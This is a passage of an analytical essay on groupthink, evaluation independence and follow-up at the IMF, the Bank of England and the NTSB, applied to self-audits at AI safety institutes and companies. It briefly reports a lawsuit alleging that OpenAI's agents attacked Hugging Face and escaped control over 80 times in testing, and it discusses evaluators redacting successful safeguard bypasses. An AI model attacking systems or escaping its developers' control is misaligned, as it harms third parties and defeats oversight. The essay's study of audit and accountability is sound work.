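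The evidence of fear in British pandemic planning is weaker. Hallett says that advisers lacked the freedom to express dissenting views, but the witnesses she cites on this point mostly describe narrow requests and crowded agendas. According to one submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), "debate and challenge" within SAGE, the group that advises ministers in emergencies, had made its advice as robust as was realistic. Even if that is true, SAGE usually met only after an emergency had begun, so it could not have corrected the plans made beforehand.

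On this evidence, groupthink is a fairly good explanation for the certainty about Iraq, especially towards the end, but a poor one for the original belief. Britain's pandemic planners seem to have been hampered less by a fear of dissent than by a system in which people rarely asked the right question. These problems need different remedies. Protecting dissenters would have done little for Barclay's committee, which needed a wider remit and more time.

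### Red teams and devil's advocates

Hallett's main remedy for groupthink is the red team, which here means a group that looks for weaknesses in an institution's reasoning. In AI the term usually means people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Hallett wants the group's members to come from outside government and the civil service, so that they do not share the assumptions held there or fear for their careers. Some should know the subject, and others need only be good at critical thinking. She also wants advisers to be free to raise subjects nobody has asked about. Whitty suggested they spend about a fifth of their time on these.

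The British Ministry of Defence published guidance on red teams in 2010, and similar groups helped with the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019. Those groups did not prevent the mistakes about pandemics. Hallett suggests that some of them had the same problem as the scientific committees, because their members had little say in what they examined.

The UK government replied in January 2025 that red teams were an effective form of scrutiny. It promised a stronger central red-teaming capability and eight standing expert groups, with independent chairs, to challenge its risk assessments. A minister told Parliament that these groups were meant "to combat group-think in our understanding of risks" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). But Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reports that the government did not mention bringing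 in red teams from outside, which Hallett's argument depends on.

In a progress update, the UK government (2025) planned a red-team pilot for that autumn and a broader capability by autumn 2026, which departments could use "on a case by case basis". If departments decide when to call in a red team, the most confident ones may never do so.

Many witnesses told the Inquiry that they favoured red teams, but their support does not show how well red teams work. Psychologists have done more experiments on a related method, appointing a devil's advocate to argue against a proposal regardless of their own view. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that this led to better decisions than relying on expert advice alone. But in experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people who had been told to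 disagree. Hearing a devil's advocate could even prompt listeners to think of more support for what they already believed.

These were laboratory studies, and an outside red team may include people who sincerely think the institution is wrong. The results still suggest looking for real dissenters before assigning people to dissent. The American agencies already had experts who doubted the story about the aluminium tubes, but those experts needed someone to make the CIA answer them.

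### The same questions in AI safety

AI safety institutes and companies have some close ties, so agreement between them is less informative. METR, for example, has ties to Anthropic and to both institutes, so if they all accepted the same judgment, an evaluator should not count this as several independent opinions.

METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public, and Anthropic has changed its reports in response. That is better evidence of open argument than the Iraq analysts left. Anthropic did worse at testing its assumptions, such as the belief that its biological-weapons filters covered contractors' traffic. That mistake could happen without fear or deference if someone simply took the filters' setting for granted.

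AI forecasts are also evidence against a simple charge of groupthink. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did, and shared habits among AI researchers cannot easily explain an error that was larger outside their field.

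## What stops evaluators and staff from speaking plainly?

An evaluator can ask the right questions about groupthink and still get guarded answers or write a guarded report, often for practical reasons. An IMF economist who spends three years criticising colleagues may then need a job from one of them. An AI company employee who writes down a mistake may be creating evidence for a lawsuit.

### Careers

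When García-Silva and colleagues surveyed IMF staff for the 2024 review of the Independent Evaluation Office, only 10% agreed that experience there would help their careers. Fewer than 40% would consider working there, a share that has hardly changed since 2012.

The same survey showed the 20-point fall since 2017 in the share of staff who rated the office independent. About 60% did so, and another 33% called it somewhat independent. The panel put the fall in a footnote and wrote that staff perceptions "have not markedly changed", although a fall of that size, if real, is a marked change.

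The response rate was only 10–15%, so much of the fall could be due to who chose to reply. If people with a grievance were twice as likely to reply, a true figure of 75% for independence would show up as 60%. The low career figure is harder to explain this way. Under the same assumption, the true share who thought the office would help their careers would still be only about 18%.

The office's employment rules add to the problem. Even permanent staff work on contracts of two to three years, up to a limit of 12 years in total, and senior staff must wait through a cooling-off period before taking a regular IMF post. The wait makes it harder for a department to reward a lenient evaluator with a job, but it also deters good candidates. An evaluator on a short contract may also have to look for work while drafting a critical report.

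García-Silva and colleagues wanted to relax several of these rules. They would drop the 12-year limit, which they thought served little purpose in an office without open-ended contracts. They also wanted the Director to choose the mix of permanent and contract staff, because a small office can't reshuffle duties as easily as a large department. They thought the cooling-off period made "little sense", since anyone moving to the IMF's staff has to go through its normal recruitment process. The previous outside review, Kaberuka, Chia and Meyersson (2018), *Time for a reboot at a critical time for multilateralism*, had also asked management to examine personnel practices that discouraged staff from joining.

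The argument about the cooling-off period is the weakest of these. Even if normal recruitment is demanding, evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with the departments they have criticised if those departments help choose whom to hire. A narrower rule could bar evaluators for a year or two from jobs in the departments they had reviewed, but not from jobs elsewhere in the IMF. AI safety institutes may need a similar rule, because their staff test the models of likely future employers.

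### The rule against interference

Under its terms of reference, the IMF's evaluation office should "avoid interfering with operational activities, including current programs". But much of the IMF's work never really stops, and García-Silva and colleagues warned that a broad reading of this rule could treat everything the IMF does as ongoing, especially in the difficult countries that most need an evaluation.

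Several IMF Executive Directors and other senior officials tried a similar reading of the rule in early 2015, when the Independent Evaluation Office was about to start *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016). The IMF had lent to Greece in 2010 and replaced that loan in 2012 with another, which was still running. According to the office, these officials argued that the second loan continued the first, so any evaluation of the IMF's work in Greece would break the rule. On that reasoning, the IMF could postpone a review of a failed loan by replacing the loan with a new one.

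The office followed the majority view and evaluated only the loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal that had ended before 2015. It left out the second Greek loan, which was approved for about 90% of the amount of the first. The disagreement also left the evaluators unsure how much cooperation to expect from the rest of the IMF. Yet in 2002 the Board had strongly supported evaluating a loan to Brazil that was still in progress.

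Kaberuka and colleagues called the wording ambiguous and asked the Board to make sure the wording did not block useful evaluations of ongoing work. García-Silva and colleagues thought the existing clause was flexible enough. They pointed out that the office had evaluated the IMF's Covid-19 emergency lending while the pandemic was still affecting economies. That example shows the clause can allow an early review when the Board is willing, but it is less reassuring for an evaluator whose subject embarrasses some Board members.

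There is a good case for keeping some version of the rule, because the IMF negotiates with governments in confidence and needs to speak with one voice. If its evaluators announced during talks that its conditions were too harsh, the government's negotiators would quote them. García-Silva and colleagues suggested judging how sensitive each evaluation would be. An evaluation of the effects of a country's current loan would be among the most sensitive, while an evaluation of whether a new training scheme suited the IMF's purposes would do little harm.

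This is a better test than whether work is "current", especially in AI, where companies release new versions of the same family of models every few months. If a company or institute counted the whole Claude family as current work, for example, no rating of a Claude model would ever be old enough to review.

### Missing records

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office was entitled to see confidential IMF documents for its euro-area evaluation, but it could not get all of them. IMF staff handed over a large volume, but the office learned that officials had prepared many documents outside the regular channels and sometimes kept them in personal files. Staff helped search for papers on some sensitive matters but could not find them.

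Other papers arrived late. The evaluators received some sensitive documents only after the Managing Director intervened, and by then a draft of the report had already gone to staff for comment. They got the papers on informal Board meetings after a Board committee clarified the terms of access in April 2016, three months before the Board discussed the evaluation.

The office said it could not be sure that it had seen everything relevant. Sometimes it could not establish who had made a decision or what information they had at the time. It also could not separate the roles of management and staff. Such gaps help bad decision-makers, but they are also unfair to an official who acted sensibly on the information available and may be unable to prove it.

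The evaluators did not show that anyone had kept papers out of the files to avoid scrutiny. During a financial crisis, people write quickly to whoever needs an answer, and they may avoid the usual distribution lists for fear of leaks. But staff who expect a review have a reason to put less in writing, so a stronger evaluation office could end up with poorer records.

The IMF was also slow to review itself. Its policy required staff to review each exceptionally large loan within a year of the loan's end. The review of the first Greek loan reached the Board after 14 months, and the one for Portugal was still unfinished nearly two years after that loan expired. By then, some of the people involved could have changed jobs or forgotten details that were missing from the files.

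The evaluators' remedy was a written protocol for dealings between their office and IMF staff, which the two sides were drafting in 2016. The IMF's 2025 policy on access now specifies which documents staff may withhold. Neither helps if nobody filed the document, so an institution would also need to require staff to save the papers behind important decisions in a shared archive.

AI companies may lose evidence even faster. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reports that many developers keep data only briefly or not at all, which limits what investigators can learn after an incident. This would limit an audit of a two-year-old judgment even more, since the audit would usually start later than an incident investigation.

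### Self-censorship

Better records might have shown how far European governments influenced the IMF's work on the euro crisis. The IMF worked alongside the European Central Bank and the European Commission, which negotiated on behalf of the euro countries' finance ministers. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that this arrangement "potentially subjected IMF staff's technical judgments to political pressure from an early stage". Its first recommendation was for the Board and management to develop procedures that leave less room for such pressure.

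The growth forecasts for Greece and Portugal were too optimistic. According to the evaluators, more realistic forecasts could "potentially" have persuaded the European lenders to consider providing more money on easier terms. The lenders may therefore have had a reason to prefer the optimistic figures. This does not prove that they influenced the forecasts, because forecasters also make large errors without political pressure.

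Staff can also hold back criticism without anyone pressuring them to. In the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's evaluation of the Fund's work before the 2007–09 crisis, some staff said they felt unable to criticise the governments that own the Fund. The office gave this limited weight, saying that political constraints "may have also had some impact".

Such caution was reasonable, because self-censorship is hard to detect. A report whose author left out a criticism looks the same as one whose author had none. Evaluators mostly have to rely on what people tell them afterwards, and after a failure people look better if they say they were afraid to speak than if they admit they were wrong. One partial check is to compare what the same staff wrote about powerful and less powerful members, as the evaluators could do with the United Kingdom and Ireland.

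AI safety institutes are separate from the companies they test, but a company that disliked an institute's findings could stop giving it early access to models. The institute's staff might soften a finding to keep that access, and might sincerely believe that doing so served the public.

American transport law addresses a related problem. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and other accidents, but companies also give it safety information voluntarily. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* bars the Board from releasing volunteered information that is unrelated to its investigations if it finds that doing so would discourage others from providing the same kind. But the Board can compel companies to provide evidence when it investigates an accident, so it is in a stronger position than an institute that relies on voluntary agreements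 alone.

There seems to be no published evidence that either institute has softened a finding to keep its access. The UK institute supported a Critical cyber rating for OpenAI's two Astra models, but this was only a mild test of its independence because OpenAI had already given one of them that rating. A confidential survey of institute staff, like the one the IMF ran, would be more informative.

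Employees of AI companies may hold back from outside reviewers too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research in which groups behaved more dishonestly when their members shared the rewards, and suggests that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could have this effect. Employees may also fear that talking to a reviewer would breach a confidentiality agreement.

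The same paper recommends anonymous surveys and reporting systems. It also recommends that managers explain exactly what employees' legal obligations and confidentiality agreements cover. This explanation is easy to give and removes a fear that may be groundless. Anonymity is harder to provide, because if only three people worked on a test, their manager will have a good idea who complained about it.

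### Redaction

Even if everyone inside a company speaks freely to an embedded evaluator, the company can redact part of the report. Readers can then check whether the published argument is consistent, but not whether the redacted evidence contradicts it.

Redactions can badly mislead readers because they are rarely random. Suppose an evaluator tries ten ways of getting dangerous help from a model. Six fail and four succeed, and the company redacts the four successes because they would teach people how to get that help. The evaluator knows that the safeguards failed four times in ten, but a reader sees only six attempts, all unsuccessful. The company can avoid this by publishing the totals and withholding only the methods.

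Redaction can also make people more candid. García-Silva and colleagues published only summaries of the long written comments they received in their surveys, partly to protect respondents' anonymity. Some respondents would probably have said less if they had expected the IMF to publish their words.

The IMF also makes some secrecy temporary. Its evaluators cite internal papers that the public cannot yet read. When the euro-area evaluation came out, the IMF's archive policy was to release some of these papers after three or five years and some after 20. AI companies could set similar release dates. Details of a training method might lose most of their commercial value within a few years, and outsiders could then check the original judgment. Instructions for making a weapon would have to stay secret much longer.

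### Written admissions and lawsuits

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyber-attacks for nearly a decade. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

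In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (2026), VandeHei and Allen argue that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation". Product liability cases often depend on whether a harm was foreseeable and whether the company knew about it, so the most honest companies create the most evidence against themselves when they write down warnings and admissions. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for blander language.

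Self-audits are especially exposed to use in lawsuits, because a plaintiff's lawyer would want to show a jury the same admissions that colleagues need to read, such as "We should have noticed this in March."

Companies already face many lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight that state attorneys general announced on a single day in October, and five more from private plaintiffs. Many of the states' claims resemble earlier ones against Meta, so they bear less directly on risk judgments than California's does. But a lawyer who expects many lawsuits has reason to be careful with every document.

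The best evidence that liability suppresses findings comes from cyber insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, says that companies in that field hide the results of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Other companies then cannot learn from those results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* warns that unsettled law makes it risky for AI developers to store and share full incident data. It is too early to know whether California's lawsuit has changed what AI companies write down.

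Saying less has legal risks too. In its complaint, California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry, and says the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes this account, replying that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

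A written warning is most legally damaging to a company that did not act on it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* says that a review may help establish negligence if it shows that a company knew about a potential harm and did not respond appropriately. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's office announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. VandeHei and Allen acknowledge that a company that heeds its warnings may be able to use the same documents in its defence. Companies therefore have a legal reason to act on warnings, but also to discourage staff from writing them.

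### Protecting accident investigators' reports

American law keeps learning from transport accidents separate from deciding who is liable for them. Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in a civil suit for damages over a matter mentioned in the report. The rule dates from a 1958 aviation law. Separate rules cover investigators' factual findings and cockpit recordings.

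| Material | Can someone suing for damages use it? |
|---|---|
| The Board's accident report, including the probable cause | No |
| The investigator's factual report | Yes |
| Cockpit recordings and unpublished transcripts | Only if a judge reviews them privately and finds that a fair trial requires them |
| The airline's own memos and emails | This rule does not protect them |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2010) distinguishes the Board's conclusions from the investigator's factual report. The Code's 2011 edition lists purposes that include preserving the Board's impartiality and keeping its investigators' opinions out of the evidence that parties to a lawsuit can demand. If the Board's view of the cause could determine who paid, airlines, manufacturers and victims would have more reason to dispute its wording.

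A similar rule for AI would suit an independent body that investigated AI incidents. It would not protect a company's self-audit, because the American rule covers the Board's report and not an airline's own documents. It might not have kept an independent body's report out of California's case, because the state is asking for penalties and court orders, not damages. It also would not stop a criminal prosecution like the one the L'Aquila scientists faced.

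The main objection is that this protection weakens accountability. People harmed in an accident cannot use in court what may be the best account of why it happened, so they have to pay experts to work it out again. After a plane crash, those experts can at least start from the factual report, but after an AI incident the company may hold nearly all the evidence, including the record of what the model did. Barring the official analysis would therefore hurt victims more in AI than in aviation, unless the law also gave them the facts.

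Some proposals offer weaker protection. Brundage and colleagues describe a conditional "safe harbor", under which a company could receive a reduced penalty or immunity if it found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it. Bad faith and certain serious cases would not qualify. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues against blanket immunity for companies certified against a standard. It argues instead for clearer liability rules and a government database where companies could report incidents anonymously.

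Conditional protection gives victims more than blanket immunity would, and it rewards a company for looking for problems. But an employee who has just found a possible problem often can't tell how serious it is, so they can't know whether the protection will apply. Lawmakers could reduce that uncertainty by protecting prompt reporting in every case, while leaving the company liable for the harm.

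## What happens to the findings?

An evaluator who overcomes these obstacles and publishes a frank report still needs somebody to act on it. Uptake is what an institution does in response to findings, and it can fall far short of what the institution says it accepts. The IMF's uptake is unusually well documented because its evaluation office and four outside panels have examined what happened to the office's recommendations.

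### A recommendation's path through the IMF

When the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office finishes a report, the Managing Director gives the Board a written opinion on each recommendation. Board members usually circulate their own statements before they meet. Bal Gündüz's *Gaining Traction*, a study of the office's influence that the office itself published, describes a "rule of silence" at this stage. If a member does not mention a recommendation, the IMF takes that as support for the Managing Director's view. For example, if the Managing Director opposes a recommendation and, of the 24 members, ten support it, four oppose it and ten do not mention it, the silent ten are counted as opposed and the recommendation loses by fourteen to ten, ignoring differences in voting weight.

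The IMF's Managing Director also chairs its Board, and the chair's summing-up records which recommendations the Board endorsed. When Kaberuka and colleagues reviewed the evaluation office in 2018, the IMF's strategy department typically wrote the first draft of the summing-up, even if its own work was under review. The reviewers wanted a more neutral author, and most Board members agreed, according to the IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2018). The Secretary's Department now writes the draft, and the evaluation office can comment on it before and after the meeting.

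In its reply to the 2024 outside review, the IMF's evaluation office (IEO, 2024) pointed out that the Board formally endorses only the broad recommendations. The Board considers the specific suggestions later, when management plans its response.

Management has six months to write this plan, which sets out actions, dates and costs. The evaluation office assesses how well the plan matches its recommendations, and a committee of the Board can ask for changes. The full Board then usually approves the plan without a meeting. Recommendations probably lose most of their force at this stage, despite these checks, because management proposes what will count as carrying them out.

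Bal Gündüz compared the 75 recommendations from 16 evaluations completed between 2011 and 2021 with the 185 actions management promised in response. She rated most recommendations as calling for deep change, but the actions tended towards moderate or shallow change. Management also mostly promised outputs, such as a policy paper, whereas many recommendations described a result. The ratings are her own, and she was writing for the office that had made the recommendations, so the true gap may be smaller.

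If management promises a policy paper, staff must consider the evaluators' advice but need not follow it. Once the Board has approved the paper, the IMF can count the action as complete, and nobody formally checks whether the new policy matches the advice. In 2020, for example, the office evaluated the IMF's advice on capital flows, the movement of money into and out of countries. The IMF completed its promised actions significantly faster than for other evaluations. Yet after it revised its policy in 2022, two people who had worked on the evaluation co-wrote an article arguing that the policy still needed major rethinking.

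The Board receives an annual report on which actions the IMF has completed. The strategy department wrote these reports at first, but internal auditors took over in 2014 after outside reviewers objected that management was monitoring its own plans. The auditors do not run any of the work they check, but they report directly to the Managing Director. The evaluation office can comment on their report, though it says it lacks the resources to monitor progress in depth.

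### What a 70% completion rate means

The Board fully endorsed 56 of the 75 recommendations, endorsed 15 with qualifications and refused four. The auditors judged that by 2022 the IMF had completed 128 of the 185 actions, or about 70%. That share should rise, because management had had little time to act on the latest plans.

A high completion rate is easier to reach if management promises less. In 2018 Kaberuka and colleagues wanted the Board's committee to insist on actions that were specific, measurable, attainable, relevant and timely, because nobody could tell whether some of the vaguer ones were complete. Bal Gündüz found that in the plans for evaluations from 2019 to 2021, management promised no outcomes and mostly shallow changes, although the recommendations called for deeper change than before. The IMF was also completing actions faster, perhaps partly because it had promised easier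 ones.

The backlog shrank partly because the Board stopped tracking some actions. In 2020 it retired 15 of 24 open actions, had eight rewritten and kept one unchanged. It retired ten because newer IMF work covered the same issues. That may have been sensible, but the Board stressed that most of the retired actions "remained highly relevant", and the annual reports no longer show whether anyone has achieved the actions' aims.

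Changes to how people work take longest. Bal Gündüz's statistical model predicts average completion times of 1.2 years for a shallow action that delivers an output and 16 to 27.5 years for an action that is aimed at an outcome and requires a change of culture. The longer estimates are extrapolations, since her data cover little more than a decade and include only eight actions aimed at an outcome. The IMF completed five of those eight, and four of the five took at least six years.

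### Four reviews and one complaint

The four outside panels that reviewed the office disagreed on some points, such as how detailed its recommendations should be, but all thought the IMF did too little to follow up on those recommendations.

| Review | Main complaint about follow-up | What the IMF did next |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Nothing happened unless management started it | Introduced implementation plans and monitoring reports in 2007 |
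| 2013 | Management monitored its own plans, which also took too long to appear | Gave the monitoring to internal auditors and set a six-month deadline for plans |
| 2018 | 42 of 96 actions were still open, and 32 of these needed management or the Board to step in | Moved discussion of progress to formal Board meetings and sorted the backlog |
| 2024 | Too much bureaucracy, and too little ownership by the Board and staff | Said management would consider issuing written statements on progress |

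The first panel worried that management might not be properly carrying out recommendations the Board had endorsed, as the Bretton Woods Project's *Committee questions independence of IMF’s evaluation arm* (2006) reported. The second said the new process was "not working well", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IEO* (2013). Later panels read their predecessors' reports, so the four findings are not independent. The IMF has improved since 2006, when it had no formal follow-up, but each change to the procedure left management in charge of writing the plan.

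Kaberuka and colleagues gave the harshest verdict in 2018, concluding that the office had "too little impact". Of the 13 Board members who answered their survey, 11 thought its work had a fair amount of traction, and none chose the highest rating. In a 2017 staff survey, only 19% thought the office was effective at improving the IMF's learning culture, while 47% thought it was effective at supporting the Board's oversight. The panel blamed the Board for not holding management to account, and noted that managers and staff did not have to explain delays to the Board's committee in person. It also blamed management for giving senior staff little reason to care about evaluations, and the office for writing long reports without showing that its advice was practical.

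All three members of that panel had been IMF executive directors, alternates or governors, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Independent evaluations continue to lack traction at IMF* (2018). This makes them less independent than "external" suggests, but it also makes it harder for the IMF to dismiss their criticism as uninformed. The Managing Director replied in the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the External Evaluation* (2018) that she stood ready to improve implementation.

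It is unclear what staff thought of the results six years later. García-Silva and colleagues write in the 2024 review that over 30% of staff who answered their survey rated management's implementation of recommendations negatively, but their chart, as labelled, shows 15% negative and 39% positive. The labels may be swapped, because they also imply that staff opinion worsened sharply between 2012 and 2017, whereas Kaberuka and colleagues reported an improvement over the same years. If the labels are swapped, 39% were negative, which would fit the text. About a third of respondents agreed that the recommendations were specific, measurable and so on, and about a quarter disagreed. Too few staff replied for any of these figures to show reliably what staff as a whole believed.

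The IMF's response to the 2024 review shows how a recommendation can weaken. The Board broadly supported early-stage evaluations, more flexible staffing, a clearer way of choosing topics, and faster reports. Many members opposed a formal interim report on each evaluation's findings, and the Board did not endorse the recommendation on joint evaluations with other institutions. The panel also wanted management to explain any lack of progress in a written statement before each annual discussion. Board members generally agreed that management could consider this. The IMF's strategy department then drew up the plan, *Implementing Board-Endorsed Recommendations from the 2024 External Evaluation* (2024), which made the statement optional: management "will consider" one when it expects it to add value. The plan also describes the actions for management and staff as largely a continuation of current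 practice.

### The fate of the 2011 recommendations

The IMF's Board broadly endorsed the evaluators' 2011 advice on groupthink but rejected some specific suggestions. It did not want outside analysts to join Board or management discussions regularly, staff to issue reports without its endorsement, or the IMF to err more often towards emphasising risks. It also agreed with management that a call for staff to be more candid about what they did not know was too vague. These suggestions were among the most direct remedies for groupthink, because they would have exposed the staff's shared view to outsiders or made staff admit its limits.

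By 2022, the IMF had completed 65% of the actions it did promise, the lowest rate for any evaluation from 2011 to 2015. Five actions had been open for 7.7 years when the Board retired them or had them rewritten. The promise to strengthen incentives to "speak truth to power" was still open in 2018, and Kaberuka and colleagues thought its wording made progress hard to measure. The IMF was also slow to broaden its staff's professional backgrounds and hire more people with financial-sector experience.

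Yet when Kaberuka and colleagues asked senior staff which evaluations had made a difference, the 2011 report was one of the few they named. A completion rate can miss this kind of influence, because people may change how they work after reading a report even if no action in the plan requires it. It can also overstate a report's influence. The IMF had already extended its Vulnerability Exercise to rich countries in 2009, two years before the evaluation came out, and the crisis itself gave the IMF a strong reason to watch banks more closely.

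Staff opinion suggests that dissent has become somewhat easier. The share of staff who agreed that the evaluation process had created room for dissent rose from 19% in 2012 to 30% in 2023, although 37% still disagreed. The trend is uncertain because response rates fell, and the question was about the effect of evaluations in general.

Later evaluations found similar faults, but mostly in work done before the IMF could have acted on the 2011 advice. In 2014 the office reviewed the recurring problems from its first decade of evaluations and again listed silos and too little attention to risk. Its 2016 evaluation of the euro-area crisis found that the IMF had shared a widespread belief that "Europe is different", and so had worried too little about imbalances between euro countries. This resembles the earlier groupthink, but the IMF formed the view before 2011, so the finding cannot show that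 the reforms failed. The Bretton Woods Project's *Independent evaluation at the IMF* (2017), a set of informal notes from a later meeting, mentions a "significant degree of group-think" and calls such problems a perennial struggle for the IMF. The notes are weak evidence, but they suggest that people who followed the IMF closely did not think it had solved the problem.

The IMF no longer regularly reviews the recurring problems identified by its evaluation office. After the 2014 review, the Board agreed that the office should revisit these problems every five years, and staff reported on progress in 2016. The IMF then dropped the process to streamline its work. The office can still revisit an evaluation after about ten years, but these updates contain no recommendations and lead to no formal follow-up.

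### From Bernanke's recommendation to a published report

The Bank of England acted more visibly on Ben Bernanke's recommendation that it study its forecast errors. It published its evaluation in January 2026, 21 months after he reported. This was not unusually fast, since the IMF usually completes actions that produce an output in the second year after its Board approves the plan.

This recommendation was easier to carry out than a call for candour because it described a specific piece of work, which staff could do without first changing how the Bank hired or promoted people. Anyone could see whether the Bank had published the work. After its failure on inflation, the Bank would also have looked bad if it had ignored the advice.

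The published report shows that staff examined the errors, but not that the Bank now forecasts better or listens more to people who doubt its forecasts. The staff's promise to record judgments more systematically will take longer to check. One new report, a decade after the last large one, is weak evidence of a lasting habit. A better test would be whether the Bank publishes another frank evaluation when it is under less public pressure.

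### Publishing every reply

The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot compel anyone to follow its safety recommendations, but it can make a refusal public. When it sends a recommendation to an airline, a manufacturer or a regulator, it publishes the recommendation's status and whether it considers the response acceptable. US law also requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer the board's recommendations to the department within 90 days and to give reasons for any refusal.

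Recipients have acted acceptably on a little over 80% of the transportation board's recommendations, by its own count. This is not directly comparable with the IMF's 70%. The IMF's auditors check whether management has completed the actions that management wrote, whereas the board judges whether a response satisfies the recommendation itself, which is a stricter test. But the board's record covers decades, which gives recipients more time to act, and its investigators may avoid recommending things they expect everyone to refuse.

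The rate also counts a new warning label and a redesigned railway equally. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the transportation board called for systems that would stop a train automatically if its driver made a dangerous mistake. Congress made such systems compulsory on many lines only in 2008, a month after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them at the end of 2020. Public tracking helped keep the recommendation under consideration for nearly 40 years, but it did not get the railways to adopt it everywhere.

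Outside reviewers of AI companies could publish the companies' replies in the same way. For example, if METR kept a public list of its recommendations to Anthropic, with Anthropic's reply and METR's verdict on each, readers would not have to work out from later reports what Anthropic had done.

### What goes with uptake?

The IMF has been better at completing shorter plans. For evaluations from 2011 to 2015, the plans it carried out in full had fewer than ten actions, while those with the lowest completion rates had 11 to 17. The IMF also tends to take much longer over recommendations that would require moving substantial resources between areas.

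Attention from senior people may help too. Kaberuka and colleagues recorded how many of the 24 Board offices sent an executive director or alternate, instead of a more junior adviser, to discuss each evaluation. For the evaluation of the euro-area crisis, 96% did, and the IMF completed around 80% of the resulting actions within two years. For a 2016 evaluation of the IMF's use of data, only 58% did, and the resulting actions were among the slowest. But the IMF acted as quickly on an evaluation of how it evaluates itself, which had 71% senior attendance, as it did on the euro-area evaluation. The data project was also unusually complex, and the pandemic delayed it.

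None of this shows that attention or a short plan caused the IMF to act. Senior people pay attention to subjects that already matter to them, and they would probably have pressed for change anyway. Bal Gündüz suggests that the IMF moved quickly on some evaluations of the crises because it gave priority to learning from those crises, partly through reviews it had already planned. Her statistical model allows for differences between evaluations, but it cannot show what the IMF would have done without the advice. The same problem applies to the Bank of England, because its failure to forecast inflation led to Bernanke's review and also gave the Bank its own reasons to study its errors.

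An evaluation office could get better evidence by asking the institution, before the report comes out, to list the changes it already plans to make. A later reviewer could exclude those and compare the remaining recommendations that the board endorsed with those it refused. If the endorsed changes happened no more often than the refused ones, the board's endorsement would have made little difference. If they happened more often, the evaluators could claim only some of the credit, because boards tend to endorse the changes they find easiest to accept.

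## What could a self-audit look like at an AI safety institute or company?

An AI safety institute could build a self-audit largely from practices that other bodies already use. Staff would record their risk judgments in a dated register. Each year, reviewers would draw a sample, ask people who had no part in those judgments to re-rate them on the evidence available at the time, and classify any errors. The institute would publish the findings with a written reply, and somebody would later check what had changed.

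| Step | Who already does something similar | What would be new in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Register judgments | Canadian intelligence analysts put numbers on theirs | Recording the reasons, and what would change the judgment |
| Draw a sample | The IMF's evaluation office picks topics by a published procedure | A random draw that includes judgments nobody has complained about |
| Re-rate them | METR judged one of Anthropic's conclusions separately from the support for it | Hiding the outcome from the raters where possible |
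| Classify errors | The Bank of England separates shocks from faults in its models | Categories that suit AI tests |
| Publish with a reply | The IMF publishes management's comments with each evaluation | A deadline of weeks |
| Check what changed | The IMF's internal auditors track management's promises | Checking whether the change worked as well as whether staff made it |

The right-hand column contains proposals, some of which draw on published work about AI. For example, METR advised Anthropic to make more predictions, Brundage and colleagues suggested that audit findings should lapse when a key assumption fails, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case justify how long it stays valid.

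One real judgment can show how the steps would work. In December 2025, AISI published an estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, two new models had exceeded both that trend and a faster one that AISI fitted in February. Much of the evidence is public, but an auditor would need AISI's own data to reach a final verdict on the estimate.

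### Writing the judgment down

A register entry needs an exact claim, a probability or range, the reasons, the evidence that would change it, the decisions that depend on it, and a review date. Someone other than the author should check that a stranger could score it. Staff could add to an entry later but not overwrite it.

The cyber estimate shows why the exact claim matters. AISI's summary and the headline findings in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* both omit the "upper bound" caveat. In May, AISI referred to "our November 2025 estimate of 8 months". An auditor could fairly score the figure as a central estimate, because AISI later used it as one.

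AISI's report tracks the pace of progress "to help inform how governments prepare". AISI said the report was not a forecast, but governments can't prepare without assuming something about the future. An entry should therefore separate the description of the past from expectations about the future, as in this invented example.

| Field | Invented entry for November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Description | Since early 2023, task length has doubled at least every eight months |
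| Expectation | 80% chance that a refit in May 2026, with the same tests and start date, gives a doubling time of 6 to 10 months |
| Reasons | The trend will continue, and a larger token budget would change little |
| What would change it | Two models in a row far above the trend, or a large gain from raising the token limit |
| Used for | The National Cyber Security Centre's advice to businesses |

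A similar entry for Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, would have given an auditor something to score, such as "a 70% chance that no model solves it before June 2027".

### Choosing what to review

Suppose a year's register holds 200 judgments, 20 of them badly reasoned, and only two of those 20 lead to visible trouble. Incident investigations will find at most those two. A random draw of 15 judgments has about an 80% chance of including at least one of the 20. Reviewers could then add the five judgments that the biggest decisions depended on.

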